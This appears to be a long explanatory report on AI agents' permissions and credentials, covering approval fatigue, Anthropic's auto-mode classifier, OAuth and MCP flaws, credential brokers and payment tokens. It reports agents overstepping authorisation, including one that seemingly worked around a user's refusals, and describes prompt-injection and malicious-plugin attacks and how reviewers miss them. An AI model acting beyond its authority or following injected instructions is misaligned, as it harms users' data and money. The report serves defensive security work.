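Michael and Roesner conclude that these products tend towards one of two extremes: frequent prompts or an automated reviewer that the user can barely see or control. They also surveyed 21 permission systems, mostly from academic papers, that let users set their own rules. Only six of these treat third-party tools, such as plugins, as a possible adversary. Most guard against an agent that makes mistakes or follows injected instructions.

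### Approval fatigue

Even a prompt that names everything the user needs to know only works if she reads it. People pay less attention when they have to approve many requests, which is called approval fatigue. The most detailed figures on it come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which explains why the company is replacing most of the prompts in its coding agent with an automated reviewer.

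Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. This does not necessarily mean they are careless, because most prompts are for safe, routine commands, and an attentive user might also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They evidently read plans more critically, although they may reject some because they prefer a different solution rather than because they see a danger.

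An experiment gives better evidence because the right answer was known. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

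The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but Anthropic does not say how the vendor decided when the command would appear. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who worked quickly from the start.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

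Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of problems with agents' access to files, most of them from GitHub, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack, and 83 a flaw whose impact nobody had demonstrated. The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

How users approved actions was a contributing factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, often through what programmers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt did not give enough information, and a few reports involved both problems. For example, when a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file, its prompt displayed a dense shell script and offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. Accepting that offer would also have approved later edits to other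 files.

These reports can't be used to estimate how often agents cause harm, because people rarely post about sessions that went well. Users noticed most of the harm immediately, but in 8% of the cases where it is known whether they noticed, they never did. Those cases typically involved the silent theft of credentials.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that lets an agent run commands without asking the user to approve each one, but holds back its changes until the user has reviewed them. When a program tries to read a sensitive file, YoloFS asks the user immediately. In the `cargo build` example, the user would see a request to read her SSH key and could refuse it. In 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and interrupted the user less. The design would help against a local plugin that searches for keys, but it would not protect a card number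 already in the model's context, because the model can write that number into a call without opening a file.

### What users say about their own attention

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked people who use agents for software work how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

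People often overestimate their own diligence, so participants may pay less attention than they reported. The sample came from professional contacts and online communities, and may include many people with strong views on permissions.

The answers about particular kinds of request are more useful for judging the risk to credentials. Three-quarters of the respondents said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. This caution about changes is a sensible way to avoid damaged files, but it does little to protect a password, because a thief only needs to read it.

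At the same time, 61.7% said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data. These users could follow their rule only if the prompt showed that the data was sensitive. A request to read a settings file may look harmless even if the file contains an API key.

One interviewee said he refused several of Codex's requests while it was debugging a program, and after a while it stopped asking but kept working. He could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around his refusal. Salerno and colleagues suggest that agents should distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. For example, if the traveller refuses to send her card number to one plugin, she may not want the agent to send it to another.

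### Rules that users write in advance

If repeated prompts tire people, they might do better to decide once, before the agent starts, what it may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent that carried out 18 actions during a day of travel. The assigned tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven, which Yan calls "overreach", went beyond the tasks, for example by reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

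One group approved or refused each action. In another, a model let some actions through and asked the participant about the rest. The last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| Group | Participants | Overreach blocked | Average number of prompts | Average time, including writing rules |
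|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142.1 seconds |
| Review by a model | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120.0 seconds |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 128.8 seconds |

The group with its own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved every action. It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

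The rules did little because most postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. In this group, 148 overreach actions went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of them when the agent asked.

The rules for private information are the closest to the problem of credentials. None of the required actions needed private information, so choosing "never" would not have blocked any of them. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask". When the agent then asked to read private messages, 17 of those 23 agreed. In the group that was asked to approve every action, 12 of 34 agreed to the same request.

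It is unclear why people with their own rules approved more. Writing a rule may have made them feel they had already taken precautions. But participants who chose "never" did not see these prompts, so the people who saw them may have been more permissive to begin with. Not every approval was a mistake, either. Yan defined overreach by the assigned task, and some participants may have been happy to let the agent read their bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

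In Yan's experiment, people asked to approve every action blocked overreach far more often than Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands. It may have helped that Yan's prompts described the data, recipient or amount in plain language, and that there were only 18 of them. However, the experiments differ in too many other ways to show how much the wording matters.

Participants in all three groups reported similarly high levels of control, so feeling in control did not indicate better protection. The day was simulated, with no real money or private data at stake. Yan also added participants to the group with rules after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar when those participants were excluded.

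Yan suggests turning repeated approvals into narrower rules that the user confirms. The agent could then message a familiar recipient without asking but would still ask about a new one. Under such a rule, the traveller could approve her usual airline once and still see a prompt before her card number went to an unknown company. Salerno and colleagues would caution that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline and should not count as a preference on their own.

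### The case for automated review

Anthropic concludes from its figures that software should do most of the checking. In auto mode, Claude Code no longer prompts the user about each action. Instead, a classifier, a language model instructed to spot dangerous actions, checks the riskier tool calls and blocks those it classifies as harmful or unauthorised. Claude then tries another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user again. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's main individual and team plans on 14 August 2026.

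Anthropic also gave the classifier the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment, and it blocked 89% of them.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If people and the classifier had both checked every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone. The classifier's success rate also did not fall as sessions grew longer. For commands and reviewers like these, continuing to ask people about every command would interrupt them often and add very little safety.

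Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

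Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action and keeps text injected into tool results from reaching it. A separate program scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious instructions.

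That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a set of code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

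### Objections to replacing the user

Anthropic tested its own product, and it designed or commissioned the main comparisons. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own projects at risk, and they may have assumed that nothing bad could happen. They might have been more careful with their own files. The very high approval rate among ordinary users weakens this objection, but it does not show how often those users miss a dangerous command.

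The task is a bigger problem when applying the result to credentials. The testers judged commands during coding, and none of the published figures measure whether a person or a classifier would stop a card number from reaching the wrong plugin. This gap has mattered more since 22 October 2026, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The company says it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but the published data concern only Claude Code.

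The flight booking would be difficult for such a classifier to judge. The traveller asked for a flight, and the call would book one with a card she had supplied. The malicious plugin's advertising would probably not affect the classifier's decision, because it relies mainly on her request and the tool call. But the same evidence would fit the honest plugin. The earlier version had a rule against sending data to a service the user never specified. A strict reading of that rule would block both plugins unless she had named one, while a looser reading could allow both.

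Anthropic has since put sending secrets to outside services in a category that the classifier is designed never to approve. To send one, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. This rule suits coding well, because programmers seldom need to send secrets to outside services. But a booking agent may have to send a card number to a company for the first time, and the rule would then require the human decision that auto mode was meant to replace.

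Yan's experiment also raises doubts about asking people to review only the difficult cases. The model referred all seven overreach actions to participants, who received 10 prompts instead of 18. They still approved 46.1% of the overreach, slightly more than the 40.3% in the group that was prompted for every action. Fewer prompts did not make participants stricter, though 18 actions may be too few for fatigue to matter much.

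Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but objects that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. That error rate may be acceptable for accidents, but an attacker can repeat an attempt on many users and needs only some attempts to succeed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

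Willison is more worried about prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned a separate test of this from Trajectory Labs, which wrote 72 scenarios in which outside content contained malicious instructions and ran each one 10 times. A successful attack would have led to harm such as data theft, financial fraud or credential phishing. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with its own automated reviewer, was 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

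This is a strong result for the Claude models, but it is little evidence of how much auto mode contributed. Without any reviewer, the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to catch. The evidence is also weaker than the number of attempts suggests, because 10 runs of the same scenario are not independent tests. If each scenario counts once, 72 failed attacks are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%, at the 95% confidence level. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and a real attacker could adapt them to current models.

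The attacks also came through content that the agent read while using tools supplied by Trajectory Labs. None came from a malicious plugin's own description or relied on an operator misusing data from an otherwise normal request. The test therefore covers attacks like Rehberger's in 2023 much better than it covers the traveller's booking.

Willison wants more independent confirmation, and describes an attack that he thinks auto mode could not stop. A software package tells the agent to download some files with a helper program before running its tests. The request looks routine, but the helper program steals all the data it can reach. A reviewer that examines only the command would have the same difficulty as a person looking at `cargo build`. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

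## Delegated access in place of shared secrets

Willison's preference for agents that can't access anything harmful doesn't suit a traveller who wants an agent to book her ticket. She can still limit what each plugin receives, first by not sharing her passwords and keys.

Anyone given a user's credential can do everything the user can do with it. If the traveller gives a flight plugin her email password so it can find an old booking, the plugin's operator can also delete her messages, write to her employer and lock her out of the account. With delegated access, her email provider instead issues the plugin a separate credential, usually an access token. The token can have a limited scope (the operations it permits), an expiry time and an audience (the service that should accept it). She can revoke it without changing her password or affecting other plugins.

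Some arrangements offer only part of this. AutoInfra1's key to a developer's server, for example, was separate and revocable but not limited in scope.

### An OAuth login step by step

Many online services delegate access through OAuth. Suppose the flight plugin offers to check the traveller's calendar, which another company runs, before suggesting dates. In OAuth's terms, the plugin's server is the client, the program requesting access. The calendar company runs the authorization server, which signs the traveller in and issues tokens.

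1. The plugin's server redirects her browser to the calendar company's login page. The request includes the plugin's client ID, the scope it wants (here, reading events), the address to which her browser should return, and a value called the code challenge.
2. She signs in on the calendar company's own page, which then asks whether she consents to the plugin's request.
3. If she agrees, the calendar company sends her browser back to the plugin with an authorization code, a string that works once and soon expires.
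4. The plugin's server sends this code directly to the calendar company along with a secret called the code verifier. The company checks that the verifier matches the challenge from the first step.
5. If it does, the company returns an access token. The plugin's server attaches the token to each request it makes to the calendar.

The check in the fourth step is known as PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). It protects the authorization code, which passes through the browser and could leak there. Before the login begins, the plugin's server picks a random verifier *v* and computes the challenge *c*. Zuplo's *Credentials and registration*, a software vendor's glossary, gives the usual formula:

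*c* = BASE64URL(SHA256(*v*))

The function SHA-256 is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and BASE64URL encodes the result in characters that suit a web address. The calendar company repeats the calculation when it receives *v*. A thief who copied both the code and the challenge from the browser could not work out *v*, so he could not use the code.

The protection depends on the authorization server carrying out the check. OSV's *CVE-2025-4144* records a flaw in Cloudflare's OAuth software for MCP servers that let an attacker skip the check. Cloudflare has since fixed the flaw.

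| Secret | Traveller's browser | Calendar company | Plugin's server | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Authorization code | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Code verifier | No | Yes, in step 4 | Yes | No |
| Access token | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The model takes no part in the login. It writes a tool call to find flights on days when the traveller is free, and the plugin's server adds the token when it contacts the calendar. Because the model never reads the token, it cannot copy the token into a call to another plugin. When an agent logs in to a remote MCP server, the client is usually the agent's own software, which attaches the token to each call, so the model doesn't need to read it there either.

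The consent page is the traveller's main protection against a dishonest client. According to Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers*, any MCP client can register itself with a server set up as the guide describes. The consent page must therefore show the client's name, the scopes and the hostname that will receive the tokens. A malicious client can choose a reassuring name, but it can receive the tokens only at a host it controls, so the hostname is better evidence than the name.

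### What a thief can do with each credential

Suppose the traveller has 20,000 messages in her email account, and a thief steals a credential for it. She doesn't notice the theft for 30 days. These numbers are invented to compare a password with a broad token and a narrow one.

| Stolen credential | What the thief can do | How long it works | How she can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Read, send and delete messages, and change the account's settings | 30 days, or longer if the thief locks her out | Recover the account and change the password |
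| Broad token that renews itself | Read, send and delete messages | 30 days | Revoke the plugin's access |
| Read-only token for one hour | Read messages | At most one hour | Revoke it or wait |

A second login factor, such as a code on the user's phone, may stop a thief who has only the password. It usually does nothing against a stolen token, because the user has already completed the login that produced the token.

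Thirty days is 720 hours, so the last token works for at most 1/720 as long as the others, but the harm does not shrink in the same proportion. A program that reads 50 messages a second would copy the whole mailbox in less than seven minutes. The thief could also ask an online shop to reset her password, then read the reset link in her email. A one-hour limit is therefore much better at preventing repeated misuse than at keeping old messages secret.

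A narrower scope would help more. If the plugin needed only her free dates, a token limited to her calendar would expose her appointments but not her messages.

A malicious plugin receives a token through the normal login, so it does not have to steal one. Its operator can then do anything the traveller's permissions allow, for any purpose, and the email or calendar company sees only requests within the approved scope. If she revokes the token, the operator loses access but keeps whatever it has already copied. Delegation does not protect the card number she typed into the chat, though limited payment tokens apply a similar idea to purchases.

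### Missing checks in ChatGPT's plugin logins

In March 2024 Salt Labs, the research team at Salt Security, published flaws it had found the previous year in how ChatGPT plugins handled logins. The plugins were legitimate, but in each case one of the parties had left out a check.

The first flaw was in ChatGPT itself. When a user installed a plugin that required a login, the plugin's website sent her back to ChatGPT with a code. ChatGPT then completed the installation without checking that the person who returned with the code had started it. An attacker could begin an installation, obtain a code for his own account and send the victim a link containing it. If she clicked the link, ChatGPT installed the plugin for her but connected it to the attacker's account. The plugin could then store data from her chats where the attacker could read it.

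The second was in PluginLab, a service that developers used to build plugins. PluginLab issued codes without properly checking who was requesting them. Salt Labs used AskTheCode, a plugin that connected ChatGPT to GitHub, to demonstrate the problem. An attacker who knew the victim's email address could work out her identifier, request a code in her name and use it to reach her GitHub repositories without her clicking anything.

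The third flaw affected several plugins, including one from Kesem AI. These plugins did not check where the browser should return after a login, so an attacker could change that address in a link and have the victim's authorization code sent to a server the attacker controlled.

A more careful model would not have prevented any of these attacks, since they all took place before or outside a tool call. Keeping the password from the model solves only part of the problem, because the software on each side also has to tie the code to the right person and the right destination.

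### A malicious server and the MCP Python SDK

A more serious version of this problem became public in September 2026, in the official Python SDK for MCP, a software kit that developers use to build both agents and plugins. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) summarises the maintainers' advisory and the work of Cycode, the security firm that reported the flaw.

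Before logging in to an MCP server, an agent's software gets the login service's details from that server. The affected versions did not always check these details, so a malicious server could name the user's real login service but give the attacker's address for the step in which the software exchanges its authorization code for an access token.

A user who signed in under these conditions would see the genuine login page, with the correct address, and approve the request. The agent's software would then send the attacker the authorization code, the PKCE verifier and the client secret, a long-lived string that identifies the software to the login service. PKCE would not prevent the attack, because the software itself sent the verifier. The attacker could exchange all three for a valid token at the real service. Cycode tested the full exchange and obtained a token with all the application's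 permissions.

Two of the SDK's login methods are for programs that run unattended. With those, a malicious server could obtain login material as soon as the agent connected, without anyone approving a sign-in. The advisory rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for these methods and 6.5 for the interactive one.

Similar attacks were already known. In *mcp oauth metadata credential theft*, felixbillieres describes a malicious MCP server that combines a real sign-in page with the attacker's token address, and reports that no patch was available at the time. According to Zuplo's *Python SDK*, the current release line of the SDK already checked the issuer, the login service that answers a request. That check did not stop the attack Cycode demonstrated, because a malicious server could name the real issuer and redirect only the credentials, which a comparison of names alone would not detect.

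The fixed versions, 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, decide which login service to expect before they fetch its details, and reject any others. But for the two methods that don't involve a person, the maintainers warn that "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass `issuer=`", a setting that names the service the credentials belong to. In version 1.30.0, Python hides the warning about this setting by default, so a developer could install the update and reasonably believe that the problem was gone. Anyone who may have connected to an untrusted server also has to replace the client secret and revoke existing tokens, because the update doesn't invalidate anything already stolen.

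Other flaws in the official SDKs leaked credentials more simply, through redirects. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* describes versions of the Python SDK that followed a server's redirect to any other host and forwarded custom headers, including API keys. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) reports the same behaviour in the TypeScript SDK, where some redirects also forwarded OAuth requests containing the client secret and the refresh token, a longer-lasting credential used to get new access tokens. In both cases, a server could receive a credential it had never requested, or send it elsewhere.

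Tokens can also leak from a legitimate plugin. The German web host Mittwald offered an MCP server so that customers could manage their hosting through an AI assistant. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) reports that an attacker exploited a flaw in the server, read the session tokens of customers who had used it and compromised 56 customer projects. The attacker did not need the customers' passwords. Delegation limits what each token can do, but a plugin with many users still collects many tokens in one place.

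### MCP's rules for tokens and requests for secrets

MCP prescribes OAuth 2.1, the version of the standard that makes PKCE compulsory, for servers that require a login. It also has rules about a token's audience, the service the token was issued for. Suppose the traveller's employer has one login service for its payroll system and its travel plugin. Each should accept only tokens issued for it. Otherwise anyone who obtained a token for one could use it at the other.

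The TypeScript SDK lacked this check until October 2026, according to KIberblick, so servers built with it could accept a token meant for a different service. The corrected version leaves the check off by default. To turn it on, a developer has to specify which server the tokens should be for and add code that reads the audience from each token. If she does only the first, the server rejects every request, which makes the mistake obvious. If she does neither, the server works normally but still accepts the wrong tokens.

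A related mistake is for an MCP server to forward a token from the agent's software unchanged to another service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) calls this token passthrough and lists it as an anti-pattern. The second service can no longer distinguish the MCP server's requests from those of the agent's software, and a malicious MCP server could reuse the token for its own requests.

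The same guidance describes a confused deputy attack on MCP proxy servers, which pass requests to another company's service. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* explains the double login involved. The proxy's operator registers once with the other company and receives one fixed client ID. Each agent's software then registers separately with the proxy.

An attacker can register a client with the proxy too, and send the traveller a link that starts a login. If she has approved the proxy before, a cookie in her browser may cause the other company to skip its consent page. The proxy then receives an authorization code in her name and passes a code of its own to the attacker's client, which she never agreed to let use the proxy. The proxy can prevent this by asking her to approve each new client before contacting the other company.

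MCP has separate rules for servers that request more information from a user during a task. The November 2025 specification forbids servers from requesting passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials through a form in the agent's application. The server must instead send the user to a web page, and the application must show her the full address before opening it. Her browser then sends the secret to the server without passing it through the agent's software or the model.

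This would keep the traveller's card number out of the context, where every other plugin could receive it. It would not protect her from the plugin that requested the number, because the same operator controls the web page. A dishonest operator could also ignore the rule and put a `card_number` field in an ordinary tool's schema, so the agent's software would need to check for such fields.

### Static keys and credential brokers

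Many MCP servers do not use delegated access. An analysis by the security company Astrix found that few open-source servers use OAuth. Fixed keys appeal to developers, who can copy one into a file in a few seconds and do not have to build a login.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Secure Practices for Using MCP Servers*, which also promotes an MCP server from the identity company OneLogin, shows the usual setup. The user writes her keys into a plain-text JSON file next to the command that starts each server. A remote plugin cannot open this file, but any local server can, so a single malicious one can take the keys of all the others.

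A credential broker avoids this by keeping the keys in protected storage and adding them to requests only when needed. The model writes a placeholder instead of the secret:

```json
{
  "route": "LIS-OSL",
  "card_number": "{{travel_card}}"
}
```

The broker, which is ordinary software, replaces `{{travel_card}}` with the real card number after the model finishes writing. A prompt injection can make the model repeat the placeholder, but the placeholder is useless outside the broker. The card number also stays out of later tool calls, the agent's memory and any transcript the platform keeps.

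How much this protects the user depends on where the broker sits. The plugin receives the secret if the broker sits between the model and the plugin, but not if it sits between the plugin and another service. For instance, a local plugin that manages a developer's GitHub account could send its requests through a broker that adds her key only to requests going to GitHub. The plugin could still misuse her account while it runs, but it could not copy the key and use it elsewhere.

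The broker's operator also becomes a target. Okta's *Threat Research* describes plugins that connect Microsoft Security Copilot to other companies' security products. Customers provide passwords, API keys or OAuth client secrets, which Microsoft stores on its servers. The model therefore doesn't need to read them, but customers have to trust Microsoft to protect a large collection of powerful credentials. Okta sells identity software and has a commercial interest in such warnings, but the risk follows from the design.

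When the traveller books a flight, a broker of this kind would sit between the model and the plugin. If the model chose the malicious plugin and wrote the placeholder in its card field, a broker that filled in every placeholder would send the card number to the thief. The broker therefore also needs a rule about which plugins may receive the card number.

### "Card number, airline only"

A data-flow rule limits where a piece of data may go, regardless of what the model decides. The agent's software labels the data, tracks the label as the data moves, and checks it before each tool call. Such a rule could enforce Michael and Roesner's example policy of sending passport information only to recognised airlines. It could also restrict the use of the traveller's card number with the label "card number, airline only".

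Let *R*(*x*) be the set of recipients that may receive a piece of data *x*. If the agent combines several pieces into a new value *v*, only recipients allowed to receive all of them may receive the result:

*R*(*v*) = *R*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) ∩ *R*(*x*<sub>2</sub>) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*x*<sub>n</sub>)

The software labels each piece of data with the recipients allowed to receive it, and sends it only to them. Suppose anyone may receive a traveller's route, but only listed airlines may receive her card number. A sentence containing both may go only to listed airlines. A malicious plugin that isn't a listed airline therefore can't get the number by asking for it in a "special requests" field, because the label stays with the number whichever field it is entered in.

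The table applies the rule to four requests.

| Request | Data | Recipient | Result | What the traveller wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book through the malicious plugin | Card number and route | `cheapfares.example`, not on the list | Blocked | Blocked |
| Book through an airline's plugin | Card number and route | A listed airline | Allowed | Allowed |
| Search for fares | Route | `cheapfares.example` | Allowed | Allowed |
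| Pay for a hotel in Oslo | Card number | The hotel | Blocked | Allowed |

The rule stops the attack even if the plugin's description almost always leads the model to pick the plugin. In the earlier formula *P* = *s* × *a* × *f*, the probability *s* that the model picks the malicious plugin may be close to 1, but *P* is zero because the card number never reaches a recipient outside the list. This protection requires a list that the operator cannot edit, and even a correct list cannot help if a listed airline misuses the number or loses it to a hacker.

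The rule would forbid the last request, paying for a hotel, which is why she gave the agent her card. Adding hotels to the rule would allow the payment but also let hundreds of thousands more businesses receive her card. If she instead approved each new company herself, she would be back to answering prompts.

The label also has to stay attached to the data after the model processes it. Once a model has read the card number, no program can reliably determine which of its later words depend on it. A cautious system would have to treat everything the model wrote afterwards as containing the number, so the agent could no longer send even a weather request to an unlisted company. A filter that searched outgoing text for 16 digits would block less, but it would miss the number if the model wrote it in words. The most practical solution is to give the model a placeholder, as a broker does, and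 let the software track the real value.

### Six systems that enforce limits outside the model

Several research systems enforce limits of this kind in ordinary software, but they differ in what they control and which parties they treat as untrusted. The descriptions of IsolateGPT, Progent, MiniScope and GAAP draw mainly on the survey by Michael and Roesner. The survey discusses CaMeL and FIDES as background because neither lets users set their own policies.

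| System | What the software is meant to guarantee | Treats plugins as possible adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT | Plugins work in separate environments and exchange data only with the user's permission | Yes |
| CaMeL | Text from outside cannot change the steps of the task, and data goes only where a policy allows | Not its main concern, which is injected text |
| FIDES | A tool call cannot go ahead if the labels on its data violate the policy | Not its main concern, which is injected text |
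| Progent | Each tool call satisfies rules about the tool and its arguments | Yes |
| MiniScope | The agent gets the smallest set of permissions that the task requires | No, it trusts them |
| GAAP | Private data reaches only recipients the user has approved | It also guards against the agent's own provider |

ChatGPT's first plugins shared one conversation. Under IsolateGPT, the traveller's card number would instead stay in the environment of the hotel plugin she had paid through. The flight plugin could get it only through a central hub, which would ask her first and apply her answer to later requests. She might well say yes, since she wants the flight, but the transfer would no longer happen without her knowledge.

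CaMeL separates planning from reading. One model sees the user's request and writes a short program, while a second model, which cannot call tools, reads material from outside. For the flight, the program might look like this:

```python
flights = search_flights("LIS", "OSL", "12 May")
choice = pick_cheapest(flights)
book(choice, card)
```

A search result that contains an instruction to email the card number to a stranger cannot add that step, because the program is already written. The result can still affect which flight counts as cheapest. CaMeL records where each value came from and checks the policy before it runs `book`.

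The planning model still has to know which plugins are available, and a malicious author may have written one of the descriptions. A persuasive description could lead the model to write the malicious plugin's `book` function into the program. Separating the models would not prevent this, so the traveller would depend on the policy for `card`. FIDES similarly keeps untrusted results in variables that the planning model does not read directly, and uses labels for both secrecy and trustworthiness, but it also depends on somebody choosing the right label for each plugin.

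Progent could express the airline rule directly, for example by allowing a card number in a booking tool's arguments only if the tool belongs to a listed company. It also lets users choose among three responses to a violation. However, it is hard to write rules that cover every field where a card number might appear. MiniScope uses an optimisation program to find the fewest permissions a task needs, which would stop a calendar plugin from getting access to email. It would do little about the malicious flight plugin, because booking a flight requires payment and MiniScope treats the tool's provider as trusted.

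GAAP is the closest match to the traveller's problem. It analyses the code an agent generates to see where private data would go, asks the user about new disclosures and applies her decisions to later requests. It is the only one of the 21 systems in the survey that treats the agent's provider as a possible adversary. Most agents send everything the user types to the company that runs the model, so a card number typed into a chat reaches that company before any plugin is involved.

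These protections reduce what agents can do, or slow them down. In its developers' 2025 tests, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. IsolateGPT added less than 30% to the time taken for three-quarters of the requests its developers tested. MiniScope added between 1% and 6% to the time of a tool call. These figures are not comparable, and a benchmark whose policies fit its tasks can miss the most likely problem for the traveller, a rule that blocks a hotel payment she wants to make.

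Someone also has to write the policies. Michael and Roesner found that in systems with security labels, users could often label their own request but not the plugins or outside data. PRUDENTIA, which extends FIDES, lets users override its default policy but asks them on every request. Other systems use a language model to turn a user's plain-language wishes into rules, or predict the rules from her request. This saves effort but may reintroduce the model's mistakes into the policy.

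None of the 21 surveyed systems combines low user effort with formally defined rules and enforcement by predictable software, although Michael and Roesner believe this is achievable. No one has proved the enforcement code correct for any of these systems. The two researchers recommend starting with that code, because it is a fairly small part of an agent and a proof about it would hold however the model behaved.

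Revocation, one of the main advantages of delegated access, is also often missing. Only six of the systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. IsolateGPT and MiniScope, two of the six, allow this only between sessions, so a traveller who became suspicious of a plugin halfway through a booking would have to end the session before withdrawing its access.

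## Payment details: card numbers, payment tokens and liability for losses

If the traveller has sent her card number to the flight plugin, withdrawing the plugin's access will not get it back. A card number is also harder to restrict than a login. Her email password opens an account at one company, but shops all over the world may accept her card, so the plugin's operator can spend her money at businesses that neither she nor her agent has dealt with.

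A bank can often reverse a card payment through a chargeback. The cardholder's bank takes the money back from the seller's bank, which then tries to recover it from the seller. If the seller has disappeared, its bank usually bears the loss. There is no comparable remedy for a stolen email password, because the thief has already read the messages.

The major card networks voluntarily promise that cardholders will not have to pay for unauthorised transactions, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks. This promise goes further than US law requires, and the networks cover its cost through the fees they charge merchants for accepting cards.

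Newer payment methods may be cheaper but lack these protections. One example is stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. The association warns that agents looking for lower prices may choose them. A malicious plugin could exploit this by offering a discount for paying in stablecoins, and if the agent accepted, the traveller would be unable to get a chargeback.

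### Typed card details, wallets and payment tokens

An agent can pay by typing card details into a page, using a stored wallet or presenting a payment token, a string that stands in for the card number. Payment tokens differ from the access tokens that OAuth services issue, although both can limit what their holder may do.

| Method | What the seller receives | What limits a dishonest seller |
|---|---|---|
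| Typed card details | The card number, expiry date and security code | The bank's fraud checks and the card's spending limit |
| Stored wallet | Usually a payment or a token from the wallet company | The wallet's settings |
| Limited payment token | A string for one seller, up to an amount, until a set time | The terms of the token, which a payment company enforces |

Typing the card details works at almost any shop, but it gives the seller everything it needs to charge the card again. Bretton Auerbach, the founder of a technology company, said in CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* that a phishing page could trick an agent just by displaying an instruction in large letters to paste a card number. Tests of web agents by Ahmed and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues support his concern.

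With a stored wallet, a company such as PayPal or Apple keeps the card details and makes the payment, so the agent does not need to read the card number. However, an agent that can approve payments on its own can still pay the wrong company.

Many people already let agents use their cards. According to Inc. Russia, Noah Shinn, the founder of the personal assistant Instinct, said at a conference that almost 40% of its users link a credit card within three weeks. Linking a card does not necessarily mean that the agent types the number into websites. Shinn's customers are probably keener than most people on using agents. In a survey by PYMNTS Intelligence, only 24% of consumers said they were willing to let an agent both shop and pay.

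In *Why Shopping Agents Are a Security and Payments Headache*, Yang describes an exchange that unsettled Yuechen Zhao, a venture capitalist. Zhao had asked the agent Instinct to look up hotels on Booking.com, and it offered to fill out the booking form for him.

### The warning from six banks

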